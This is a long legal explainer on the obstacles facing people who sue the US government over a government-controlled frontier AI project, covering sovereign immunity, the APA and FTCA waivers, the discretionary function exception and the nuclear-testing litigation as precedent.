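# Suing a government over its AI project: sovereign immunity, state secrets and national-security doctrines

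## What it takes to sue a government AI project

A government AI project is an advanced AI effort that a government owns, runs or directs, either through its own staff or through a company under its orders. People whom such a project harms or alarms may sue. In the United States they would usually sue in federal court, where the rules for suing the government differ a good deal from those for suing a company. The government can be sued only if it has consented. It can keep some of the evidence secret, and judges tend to defer to it on defense and foreign affairs. Courts developed most of these rules in older kinds of disputes, such as those over military accidents, spying and wartime production, and lawyers now have to apply them to AI.

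### How far the government controls the work

The obstacles a plaintiff faces depend partly on how much control the government has over the AI model. It has the least control as a customer, because the company still trains the model and can withdraw it. By early 2026, the US military and intelligence agencies were using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, cites the company's statement that Claude was the first major language model on classified government networks. A government gains more control if it gets a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights controls the model on its own terms, because no vendor can cut it off. A plaintiff would then also have no company between them and the government to sue or question.

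A large enough customer can dictate terms to its supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which court papers of that year call the Department of War) demanded the use of Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to two courts. Pham's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* cites press reports that some in the industry feared a "partial nationalization". Strictly, nationalization means that a government takes ownership or effective command of an AI company or its models, so a company that can still refuse the government's demands, even with serious consequences, has not been nationalized.

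A company has no such choice when the government issues a command. The clearest example is the export control directive that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and thought the finding was minor. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official instead blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. AP's *Anthropic says it has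 taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

Most of the control since then has been softer. A June 2 executive order set up government vetting of new models before release and disclaimed any mandatory license. On June 26, OpenAI nonetheless launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in early July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier had made the scheme voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but later comments by Pentagon official Emil Michael give its reading some support. He named export controls among the tools he would use on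 companies that did not work with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The vetting framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article.

When a company grants a government's informal request, a plaintiff has much less to put before a judge than if the government had issued an order. An order has a date and a claimed legal basis, and a lawyer can attack both.

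Government ownership of AI companies is mostly talk so far. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government five percent. Neither article describes a completed deal, and a five percent stake would not normally give the government control of a company. The closest thing to a government AI project is probably the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to build AI for science with federal data and supercomputers. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) dates its launch to November 2025. The "Super Intelligence Force" of October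 2026, by contrast, is a group of officials who coordinate policy and deal with companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

As far as outsiders can tell, two degrees of control therefore do not yet exist, though a secret project would leave few public traces. No government agency is known to have ordered an American company to train a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of ability, and the US government does not own a frontier lab. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued against nationalization in June, and *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) was still calling for it at the end of October. On November 30, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged Washington to stop treating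 the labs' security as a private business decision, which would make little sense if the government already ran them.

### Four plaintiffs

Suppose the government takes over a lab and secretly trains a frontier model there. It later starts using the model, and enough information leaks that four people sue.

The first plaintiff is a resident who fears that the training will end in disaster and wants it stopped, though nothing has happened to him yet. The second wants money because an error by the model put him in the hospital. The third is the lab's former owner, who wants the company back or, failing that, its full price. The fourth believes that the model is watching her and wants the surveillance to end, but she cannot prove that it exists.

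### The stages of a suit

All four have to get through the same eight stages, listed here in logical order. Judges often take the early points in a different order, and some points come up more than once.

1. The plaintiff needs a defendant whom the law allows her to sue. The doctrine at work is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government unless it has consented. Congress gives consent by statute, and lawyers call such a statute a waiver. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people challenge agency action and ask for relief other than money, so the resident and the watched woman would start there. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) allows some injury claims for money. The injured man would rely on it, and would run into its discretionary function exception, which keeps immunity for policy judgments, even negligent ones. The Tucker Act sends contract and property claims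 for money to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims, and that is the former owner's likeliest route to payment.

2. Some law must give the plaintiff a claim. Consent to be sued is not enough by itself: a statute, a contract or the Constitution has to entitle this person to complain of this act. The former owner can point to the constitutional rule on takings. A taking is a government's acquisition of private property, and the Constitution requires just compensation for it. A plaintiff with no suitable statute may try an ultra vires claim, which alleges that an official acted with no legal power at all.

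3. The plaintiff must have standing: a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. This looks easy for the man in the hospital and hard for the resident, whose injury lies in the future.

4. The question must be one that courts will decide. Judges refuse to answer a political question, an issue that the Constitution leaves to another branch or for which it gives no legal standard. The government might say this of a decision to race a foreign rival to a more powerful model.

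5. There must be evidence. The state secrets privilege is the government's right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosure would endanger national security. Classification is something else, the executive's own system for marking information secret and deciding who may see it. Classification can stop the watched woman from learning enough to sue in the first place, while the privilege can take away what she needs once she is in court. British judges can in some civil cases hear secret evidence with the claimant out of the room.

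6. Only now does the court reach the merits, that is, whether the government broke the law. Deference operates here: the court decides the case but gives heavy weight to the executive's judgment. The government will also cite powers that Congress has granted it. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President put defense orders first and direct private production. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it shuts that supplier out of covered government purchasing.

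7. A plaintiff who wins still needs a remedy. Judges have discretion over injunctions, which are orders to do something or to stop, and before granting one they weigh the harm to each side and the public interest. Immunity comes back at this point as well, since a government that has consented to pay damages has not thereby consented to an order halting its work.

8. The government has to obey. Judges can hold officials in contempt, but they command no force of their own and depend on the executive to carry out their orders.

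A plaintiff has to get past every stage, while the government can end the case at any of the first seven. If the government wins before the court reaches the merits, the case doesn't settle whether the project was lawful.

### How AI cases have fared in federal court

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, July 2026) comes close to showing how often AI suits end that way. Yu and Hutson searched a government archive of federal court opinions and found 727 that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. Removing 168 in which AI was not central left 559, dating from 2006 to April 2026. They developed their categories by reading sample cases, had an AI model sort the rest, and checked a further 50 by hand.

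In 217 of the 559 opinions, AI was only a tool of litigation, typically because someone had filed papers that a chatbot wrote. In the other 342, AI was part of the dispute itself. Companies were the defendants in 265 of these, and government bodies were the defendants in 24, or about 7 percent. Eight of the 24 concerned intellectual property, including a series of suits by Stephen Thaler against the US patent office, which had refused to recognize an AI system as an inventor. None of the cases that Yu and Hutson describe involves a government training a frontier model or directing a company that does.

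The study offers suggestive evidence at best on threshold questions. Its conclusion states that hurdles such as standing and arbitration "often disposed of claims before harms could be litigated". Arbitration clauses, which send a dispute to a private tribunal, matter mainly in suits against companies. The study did not count the cases that ended at each hurdle, and it treated its reading of the parties' arguments as exploratory, so "often" is an impression and no rate can be drawn from it. The sample also consists of written opinions, and a person whose lawyer advises that the government is immune will probably never file a case that could produce one.

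Their best illustration is *Force v. Facebook*, a suit over Facebook's recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks. A federal appeals court held that the claims were barred by Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The court never decided whether the recommendation algorithm had caused harm. Section 230 protects private companies, but sovereign immunity ends a case early in much the same way.

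Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents. Safety failures and other limitations of AI systems made up 261 of the incidents, or 26 percent, and disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale made up another 84. Neither category had a clear counterpart among the topics of the court opinions. The injured man and the watched woman would therefore bring complaints of a kind that federal judges have seldom handled as AI cases. In one of the exceptions, a student who knew that the room used for a test was being monitored sued Cleveland State University, a public body, and invoked the constitutional limit on searches.

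The resident has a more basic difficulty. According to the survey, negligence law typically requires harm that has already happened, not just a risk or a near miss. The former owner would bring the most familiar grievance of the four. Intellectual property accounts for 135 of the 559 opinions, and although seizing a laboratory differs from infringing a patent, judges are used to hearing claims that someone has taken the plaintiff's property.

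## Sovereign immunity when the suit asks a court to stop or change the project

The resident and the watched woman both want a court order rather than money, and so does the former owner if an order would get him his company back. Each of them could sue a private lab for an injunction, but a federal court has no power to hear the same request against a federal agency unless the government has waived its immunity.

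### Where the immunity comes from

No clause of the Constitution gives the federal government immunity from suit; judges inferred it. The states have a firmer basis for their immunity in the Eleventh Amendment, which the country adopted soon after the Supreme Court allowed a suit against Georgia in 1793. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting in *Larson v. Domestic and Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), took the amendment's quick adoption as proof of how deeply Americans of that period believed in sovereign immunity. One old justification for the doctrine is the maxim that the king can do no wrong, but the *Larson* majority gave more practical reasons for its decision.

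A federal agency, the War Assets Administration, agreed to sell a company surplus coal from an Army camp in Texas. The agency insisted on cash in advance, rejected the company's letter of credit and arranged to sell the coal to somebody else. The company asked for an injunction against the head of the agency, and lost. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the government acts for the whole community and "cannot be stopped in its tracks by any plaintiff" with a disputed claim to property or under a contract. He thought compensation afterward was usually enough, and that Congress should decide which agencies could do without immunity.

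Critics called immunity archaic and inconsistent with modern morality. Vinson conceded that they might be right about suits for damages. Frankfurter went further, arguing that opinion had moved for a century toward making governments answer for their wrongs, and that judges' unease about immunity explained many of the decisions that had let people sue individual officials. In *United States v. Lee*, an 1882 case about land the government had seized, the justices had asked whether an owner could really have no remedy "because the President has ordered it".

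Part of Vinson's argument assumes that money is an adequate substitute for a court order, as it was for the coal buyer. That part is weak in the resident's case, because he fears a disaster that no later payment could make good. Vinson also argued that a single plaintiff should not be able to halt work that an elected government has undertaken for everybody, which probably has more force for a defense project than it had for a coal sale.

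### Suing the official instead

Lawyers have long tried to get around immunity by suing the official in charge. The Supreme Court largely blocked this approach in *Larson*. A government can act only through people, so an order that restrains an official usually restrains the government too. The judge therefore has to look at what the order would do, regardless of who is named as the defendant.

Vinson allowed two exceptions. A court may restrain an official who exceeds his statutory powers, or one whose powers, or use of them, violate the Constitution. In either case the law treats the official as acting for himself, so the government's immunity does not protect him. A wrong decision within his powers is still the government's decision. The coal company lost because the administrator had authority to judge whether buyers had met their terms, even if he judged wrongly.

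A footnote adds a limit that could matter for AI. Sovereign immunity may still bar an order against an official who has broken the law if obeying it would require affirmative action by the government or dispose of property that unquestionably belongs to it. Halting a training run only requires people to stop, but retraining a model with better safeguards or handing over its weights requires more, so the limit could block an order to do either.

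The former owner would rely on *Lee*. In that case the justices let an owner sue the officers who held his land, which the government was using as a military station and cemetery, because taking it without compensation would have been unconstitutional. But an owner in 1882 had no way to claim compensation, and Vinson explained that this constitutional argument fails when the owner can claim it. The former owner would therefore probably have to accept money, unless he could show that no law authorized the seizure, as the steel companies did in 1952.

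### The waiver in the Administrative Procedure Act

Congress allowed many more of these suits in 1976, when it passed *Public Law 94-574* and added a waiver of sovereign immunity to section 702 of the APA. The Department of Justice, in *Effect of Declaratory Judgment Act and Administrative Procedure Act*, calls it a partial waiver, and a plaintiff has to meet several conditions to use it.

The plaintiff must ask for something other than money damages and claim that an agency, or one of its officers or employees, acted or failed to act in an official capacity. If she does, the U.S. Code's *Right of review* (2017) bars a court from dismissing her suit on the ground that it is against the United States. Any injunction must name the officials who have to obey it. Judges may still refuse relief on other grounds, and they may not use this waiver of immunity to grant relief that another statute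 consenting to suit forbids, a limit that became important in 2025.

Section 701 of the U.S. Code (2011) defines an agency as any authority of the federal government, apart from a list of exclusions that includes Congress, the courts and courts martial. The Energy Department and the Pentagon are both agencies. A private lab does not become an agency by training a model for one, so a plaintiff who wants to use the APA should challenge the department's order to the lab.

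A claim under the APA itself also requires final agency action and no other adequate remedy in a court. To decide whether action is final, judges ask whether the agency has finished making its decision and whether the result will directly affect the parties. A plaintiff who meets these requirements can ask the court to set the action aside as arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's statutory power or reached without the required procedure. The APA's sentence waiving immunity doesn't require final action, so a plaintiff who sues directly under the Constitution can argue that she doesn't need to show it.

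### The President is not an agency

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a census dispute. The Commerce Department had allocated military personnel stationed overseas to particular states, which moved one House seat from Massachusetts to Washington State. The Court held that the Commerce Secretary's report was not final agency action, since the President could still revise it before sending the figures to Congress. It also declined to review the President's own step under the APA because the statute did not expressly include him. The Court added that judges could still review whether he had acted constitutionally.

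The APA's silence about the President is somewhat puzzling in a statute about executive power. Rosenblum (2023), in *Making Sense of Absence*, looks for the explanation in what people said about the President's place in government when Congress was writing the APA. An agency that makes a binding decision must normally give public notice, consider comments and explain its decision, and a court can then review it. According to *Constraining the Statutory President*, under *Franklin* the President is exempt from all of this, even when he relies solely on power that Congress gave him by statute.

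Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court extended the reasoning to a defense decision. Opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard complained that the Defense Secretary and an independent commission had broken the procedures in a base-closing statute, alleging among other things that the commission had held closed meetings with the Navy. The justices refused to review the complaint because the Secretary and the commission had only made recommendations, and the President, who is not an agency, had made the decision. It did not matter that he could only accept or reject the commission's whole list.

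A government could try to shield an AI project in the same way, by having the department recommend each big step and the President sign it. This may not always work, because in both of those cases a statute gave the decisive step to the President. Where Congress has given the power to a department head, a plaintiff can argue that the department still has to take the action and that a court can review it.

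### Decisions that Congress left to the agency

An ordinary agency can also escape APA review when a statute bars it or when the decision is "committed to agency discretion by law". The leading national-security example is the Supreme Court's *Webster v. Doe* (1988). In 1982 a covert CIA electronics technician with consistent ratings of excellent or outstanding told a security officer that he was homosexual. The Director dismissed him. The National Security Act allowed the Director to dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States.

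The justices concluded that the word "deem" left judges with no standard to apply. Judges could not tell a justified dismissal from an unjustified one without cross-examining the Director on his view of the nation's security. The technician therefore could not use the APA to argue that his dismissal was unnecessary.

The technician's constitutional claims survived. The majority held that Congress must be clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court, and that it had not been clear in this statute. The government objected that the suit would mean "rummaging around" in the CIA's affairs. The majority replied that federal judges already heard job discrimination suits against the agency, and that the trial judge could control what the technician's lawyers saw.

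Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He did not understand how a decision could be unreviewable and yet reviewable for constitutional defects, and he thought it untenable that every constitutional violation must have a judicial remedy. One of his examples was sovereign immunity, which keeps courts from hearing some constitutional claims. He also made a good point against the majority's test when he wrote that even this statute contained some law to apply, since it surely did not allow the Director to fire a man to give the job to a cousin.

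The ruling helps the woman under surveillance, who can invoke the constitutional limit on searches. It helps the resident much less, because no provision of the Constitution plainly forbids the government from running a dangerous experiment.

### Ultra vires claims

A plaintiff whom the APA does not cover may still have an ultra vires claim. The officer suit in *Larson* only gets her past immunity, so she also needs this claim if no statute gives her a right to sue. Courts recognized such claims long before the APA, but the Supreme Court has since made them very hard to win.

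In *Dalton*, the appeals court had reasoned that a President who exceeds his authority under a statute also violates the separation of powers, so courts may hear any such complaint as a constitutional claim. The Supreme Court held that exceeding statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution. Otherwise, the exception in *Franklin* for constitutional claims would cover every claim that a President exceeded a statute. The justices assumed that courts can hear some statutory claims against a President outside the APA, but not where the statute leaves the choice to him, as it did with the shipyard.

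In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowner challenged the commission's license for a private facility to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The relevant statute allowed only parties to the licensing proceeding to seek review, and neither of them was one. They argued that they didn't need the statute because the commission had acted ultra vires, but the Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three.

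Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion limits ultra vires claims to cases where an agency acts entirely in excess of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. Nobody can bring such a claim if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has closed every other route. He quoted an appeals court that had compared the claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. In his view, Texas and the landowner had presented an ordinary argument about the limits of the commission's authority as an ultra vires claim. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports legal experts' view that the ruling could also make presidential actions harder to challenge. Anthropic's ultra vires claim in its dispute with the Pentagon failed the following year.

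Requiring a specific prohibition would hurt almost anyone who challenged an AI project today. If the resident argued that a statute on energy research does not authorize training a frontier model, Kavanaugh would presumably call that an ordinary dispute about authority. The resident would have a far better case if Congress had forbidden the department to train models above a stated size without an outside safety review, and the department had skipped the review.

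### Claims that rest on a contract or grant

In 2025 the proviso about other consent statutes became an obstacle for researchers who had lost federal grants. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Department of Education v. California*, an interim order, that the APA waiver does not cover orders enforcing a contractual duty to pay money. The Tucker Act sends those claims to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money.

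A larger case followed in August. Acting on a series of executive orders, the National Institutes of Health had issued internal guidance about research it would no longer fund and then canceled existing grants. The University of Washington's *Supreme Court Rules on NIH Grant Cancellation* (2025) values the canceled grants at more than $783 million. A district judge struck down both the guidance and the cancellations. In the Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), five justices suspended the ruling on the cancellations because that dispute probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A different five left the ruling on the guidance in force. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was the only member of both majorities.

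Barrett treated the challenge to the guidance and the challenge to the grant terminations as separate claims, since striking down the guidance would not by itself restore anybody's grant. She accepted that plaintiffs might have to sue in one court and then in the other, because the Court of Federal Claims may not hear a case while another court is considering substantially the same facts. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that suits against the United States are available "by grace and not by right".

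Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed because he thought a court that could strike down the policy could also undo the cancellations that resulted from it. Justice Neil Gorsuch would have suspended the whole ruling, and he argued that an order reviving a grant is in substance an order to pay. He also insisted that lower courts had to follow the reasoning in these orders even though they were interim.

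An AI company could face the same problem if its contract forbade the Pentagon to use a model for mass surveillance, the Pentagon did so anyway, and the company asked a district court to stop it. Government lawyers would argue that the company's right comes from a contract, so the case belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. The 2025 orders were about payment and don't settle this question. If the government won on it, the company might collect damages while the surveillance continued. The government couldn't use this argument against the resident or the watched woman, because neither has a contract with it.

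### One order to begin a training run

Suppose an official at the Energy Department signs an internal memo telling staff to start training a frontier model on Monday. The resident obtains the memo and sues under the APA. Sovereign immunity does not bar his suit, because he is asking for a court order and the department is an agency. He then has to show that the memo is final agency action.

He would argue that the department's decision is complete and that the danger he fears could begin without another one. The government would reply that the memo only governs what federal employees do with federal computers and changes nothing for anyone outside. The government probably has the stronger argument. Barrett doubted whether even the grant guidance was final, though it governed which research the agency would pay for. An order with immediate effects on outsiders meets the test much more easily.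 The export control directive to Anthropic is an example, but the obvious plaintiff there is the company.

Even if the memo is final, the resident has to find a law that limits it. If the department's statute allows whatever research the Secretary deems advisable, the government will cite *Webster*. The resident might have a stronger argument based on a condition Congress attached to the funding, or on a duty to study environmental effects first. Opponents of particle colliders have tried to enforce that duty.

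The department's own rules are another possible source. In *Webster* the government conceded that an employee could use the APA to claim that the CIA had broken its own regulations. This did not help the technician, because the appeals court had read those regulations as preserving the Director's discretion. Binding safety rules for training runs would give the resident something to enforce, unless they preserved similar discretion for the department.

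If the President signs the memo instead, the APA no longer applies to the order. The resident then has to allege a constitutional violation or an ultra vires act of the narrow kind that might survive *Dalton*. He can also look for a later step by the department to challenge under the APA. The grant guidance carried out executive orders, yet the justices left in place, for the time being, an APA ruling against it. But the resident would again need a final action, and if a statute gives the choice to the President, the government will argue that the department was only carrying out that choice.

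It is harder to say whether the waiver covers a military commander's order, because the APA's definition of an agency excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war or in occupied territory". That exclusion fits an officer at a forward base who has a model retrained on battlefield data during a war. The waiver then does not apply, and anyone suing to stop him has to show under *Larson* that he exceeded his statutory powers or violated the Constitution. The exclusion clearly does not cover an officer who starts a training run at a data center in Virginia in peacetime, so he is in the same position as the Energy Department official.

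The difficult case is the Virginia data center when the model it trains is directing drones overseas during a war. The APA does not define "in the field" or "time of war". The government would argue that the field is now wherever people operate the weapons from, and a plaintiff would argue that Congress meant a place where armies fight.

The watched woman could get past immunity in all three versions if she can show an unlawful search, though she would still have to prove that the model exists. Under *Webster*, she can bring a constitutional claim against a department. The justices in *Franklin* left open the possibility of such a claim against a President's order, and under *Larson* a court may restrain a commander who violates the Constitution.

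## Sovereign immunity when the suit asks for money, and the protection of contractors

The man hospitalized by the model's error wants money, so he has to sue the government under the FTCA. If a company built the model, he may also be able to sue the company, which is often the better case because a contractor does not share the government's immunity.

### What the FTCA allows

Before 1946, a person injured by a federal employee could usually get compensation only by persuading Congress to pass a private bill, a law benefiting one claimant. Contino and Kuersten (2023) report in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* that there were more than 1,700 such bills in 1939 and 1940, of which over 300 became law. The FTCA moved these disputes to the federal courts. It lets people sue the United States when a federal employee, acting within the scope of the job, negligently or wrongfully injures them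 or damages their property. The government is liable only where a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the act took place, so the man needs an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

Anyone who wants to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act must first send the agency a written claim, normally within two years of the injury. The claim has to name a sum, which usually caps what the claimant can recover. If the agency refuses, the claimant has six months to sue, and if it does not answer within six months, the claimant may treat its silence as a refusal. The two years can start later if the claimant could not have known what caused the injury, which could matter a great deal when the model is secret. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The government paid out about $525 million under the statute in fiscal year 2022.

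The FTCA covers the acts of employees, including officers, members of the military and other persons who act for an agency. An AI model probably doesn't qualify, so a plaintiff would do better to blame a person, such as the official who deployed the model without enough testing or gave it access to systems it did not need. But the government has its best defense against claims over those kinds of decisions.

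A plaintiff suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) also has to prove that somebody was at fault. Many states make a company pay for harm from very dangerous activities, such as blasting, even if it took every precaution. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that the FTCA does not allow such claims against the government. A state could decide that running a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, but its rule would apply only to private labs.

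### The discretionary function exception

The government keeps its immunity for any claim based on a discretionary function, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". It has used this discretionary-function exception to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos, Agent Orange and HIV. Judges apply the two-step test that the Supreme Court set out in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and developed in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991).

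Courts first ask whether the employee had a choice. If a federal statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action and the employee did something else, the exception does not apply. In *Berkovitz*, a child had allegedly caught polio from a vaccine that regulators licensed without first receiving the required test data. The regulators had no discretion to skip that requirement, so the suit could proceed. A general duty to promote safety does not remove an employee's discretion, and neither do a few mandatory words in a document that otherwise leaves matters to the employee's judgment.

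If there was a choice, judges ask whether it was the kind that public policy could influence. The official need not have thought about policy. Under *Gaubert*, courts presume that a choice was grounded in policy whenever the rules allowed the employee to choose, and they apply the same test to a technician as to a cabinet secretary. Negligence is irrelevant to the test, though some courts refuse immunity for plain carelessness. An inspector who skips a machine to take a smoke break, for example, is not making policy. An appeals court let a man sue over toxic mold on food at a naval base for much the same reason.

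Suppose an official deploys a model with a known error rate because she thinks delay would help a foreign rival. Her decision is a very clear case of protected discretion. But if a binding rule required a safety test before deployment and she skipped it, the exception no longer protects the government. An agency that worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to write its AI safety rules as loose guidance.

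Appeals courts disagree about whether the discretionary-function exception applies when an official violates the Constitution. Most hold that it does not, because no official has discretion to do that, but a minority apply it anyway. The disagreement could matter to the woman who believes that the model is watching her. The FTCA's list of barred intentional torts does not include invasion of privacy, so she could add a claim for money to her request for a court order. An unconstitutional search might defeat the government's defense in most of the country. Her claim would still have to rest on state law, because a constitutional violation cannot be the basis of an FTCA claim.

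The Supreme Court considered the FTCA again in *Martin v. United States* (2025). As the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains, FBI agents raided a family's house by mistake, and the agent in charge blamed his GPS device. The FTCA generally bars claims for assault, false arrest and some other intentional torts, but a 1974 proviso allows six of them when the employee is a federal officer with power to search, seize evidence or make arrests. The appeals court read the proviso as also overriding the discretionary function exception, but it still threw the case out, reasoning that state law cannot make the United States liable for what federal officers do within their authority.

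The justices unanimously rejected both parts of this reasoning. According to SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States*, they held that the proviso overrides only the exception for intentional torts, and that the supremacy of federal law gives the government no defense to an FTCA suit. The family got another hearing, where the government could still argue that choosing how to find the right house is a discretionary function. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote separately that there was reason to doubt this argument. If lower courts agree with her, the man in the hospital would have a better chance of winning if an official simply trusted faulty software.

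### Injuries in war, abroad and in uniform

The FTCA also preserves immunity for claims arising from the military's "combatant activities" in time of war. A trial court applied this exception to the 1991 Gulf War in a case where an Army sergeant blamed toxins and military medications for his child's birth defects. The exception would almost certainly cover claims arising from a model that picks targets during a war.

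Another exception covers any claim that arises in a foreign country, and the place of the injury decides whether it applies. In a 2017 case, Air Force officials in California had approved a pregnant woman's move to a base in Spain with poor medical facilities. Her daughter was born early there and was injured at birth. The family could not sue, even though the alleged negligence happened in California and American doctors diagnosed the injury after the family came home. An AI model that runs in Virginia and injures someone in Berlin would raise the same problem.

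Members of the armed forces are in the worst position, because of a rule that is not in the statute. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot use the FTCA for injuries that arise from their service. It rejected claims over a fatal barracks fire and over Army surgery, including an operation in which a surgeon left a towel in a soldier's stomach. The justices have since said that such suits would damage military discipline and that service members already receive benefits. Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), which criticizes the rule, counts about 1.33 million people on active duty and 770,000 in the National Guard and reserves. A soldier hurt in a Pentagon test of an autonomous vehicle would probably have no claim against the government.

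### The nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons testing is the closest precedent for a dangerous government technology program. Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, set off more than a hundred bombs in Nevada. The President approved each series of tests. Congress had told the AEC to protect health but had let the agency decide how. For each series the AEC chose a test manager, who could postpone an explosion because of the weather. Officers under him carried out the plans for radiation safety and public information.

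People exposed to the fallout sued in August 1979. Eventually, almost 1,200 named plaintiffs alleged some 500 deaths and injuries. The trial judge picked 24 of their claims to decide first. He heard 98 witnesses and admitted more than 1,692 exhibits, according to the District of Utah's *Allen v. United States* (1984). He ruled for the government on 14 claims and against it on nine, and left one open.

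The judge found that the government had failed to monitor the fallout fully or to warn people about it. For instance, the AEC had decided not to test milk, to avoid alarming the public, and had given radiation badges to only some residents. He accepted that the decision to test bombs was discretionary, but he thought the exception did not cover how lower-ranking staff had carried out the program.

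Soon afterward the Supreme Court rejected this distinction in a case about aircraft inspections, holding that immunity depends on the nature of the conduct, not the employee's rank. An appeals court then reversed all nine rulings against the government in *Allen v. United States*. Judge Logan (1987) wrote that nobody had identified an occasion on which test staff ignored a specific AEC procedure. If the staff had a free hand, as the plaintiffs argued, he reasoned that this only proved they had discretion. He relied on an older case in which two shiploads of fertilizer exploded under a government export program and the Supreme Court found every contested decision immune. Logan wrote that the plaintiffs were "probably correct" that the government could have made better plans, but that this did not make it liable.

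Judge Monroe McKay agreed only because he felt bound by precedent. He called the FTCA largely a false promise in all but "fender benders" and perhaps some medical cases. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 1988, as the District of Nevada's *Roberts v. United States* (1989) notes. Uranium miners had already lost on the same exception, according to ELR's case summary, *Begay v. United States* (1985).

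Claims on behalf of 220 people who had worked at the Nevada site did better, at least for a time. The plaintiffs alleged that the government had been negligent in protecting the workers from radiation. In 1992 Judge Norris wrote an opinion that allowed the claims to go forward because the government had to prove that the exception covered the alleged conduct and had not yet done so.

### The law that replaced the contractors

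Some victims tried suing the contractors, none of which had sovereign immunity. These private organizations, including the University of California and Sandia Corporation, had done much of the work. When the AEC took over the weapons program from the military, contractors employed about 38,000 of its 44,000 workers.

Congress closed this route in October 1984. Under the new law, anyone with a radiation injury from a contractor's part in the tests could sue only the United States, and only under the FTCA. The law also applied to past acts and pending suits. Once the Attorney General certified that a case was of this kind, the government replaced the contractor as the defendant. The Justice Department argued that the government was the proper defendant because it had made all the decisions and was reimbursing the contractors for their legal costs and liability.

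Military and civilian participants in the tests challenged the law, arguing among other things that it took their property and denied their right to a jury. Judge Anderson (1987) upheld it in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation*. He reasoned that nobody has a vested right in an injury claim until a court has given final judgment, and that Congress had moved these claims to the FTCA rather than abolishing them. But the government, now the only defendant, won after invoking the FTCA's exceptions for discretionary functions, combatant activities and foreign injuries, together with *Feres*.

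In 1990, Congress agreed to compensate the victims, 28 years after the last of the Nevada tests at issue in *Allen*. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, it apologized to them and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain areas downwind and later developed one of a list of diseases. They did not have to prove negligence or show that fallout had caused their particular cancer. The program lapsed in 2024, and in 2025 Congress revived it and raised the payment to $100,000.

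Congress could do the same for AI, and could replace an AI lab with the government as defendant in lawsuits already under way. The nuclear cases may be a slightly pessimistic guide for the man in the hospital, because he can point to one error on one day, while the families in Utah had to connect cancers with fallout from years before. But the appeals court ruled against the families without deciding the question of causation.

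### Suing the officials personally

The Westfall Act of 1988 makes federal employees, including the official who deployed the model, immune from ordinary injury claims over anything they do within the scope of their jobs. If the Attorney General certifies that the employee was doing his job, the United States becomes the defendant instead. The employee stays immune even if one of the FTCA's exceptions then defeats the claim against the government.

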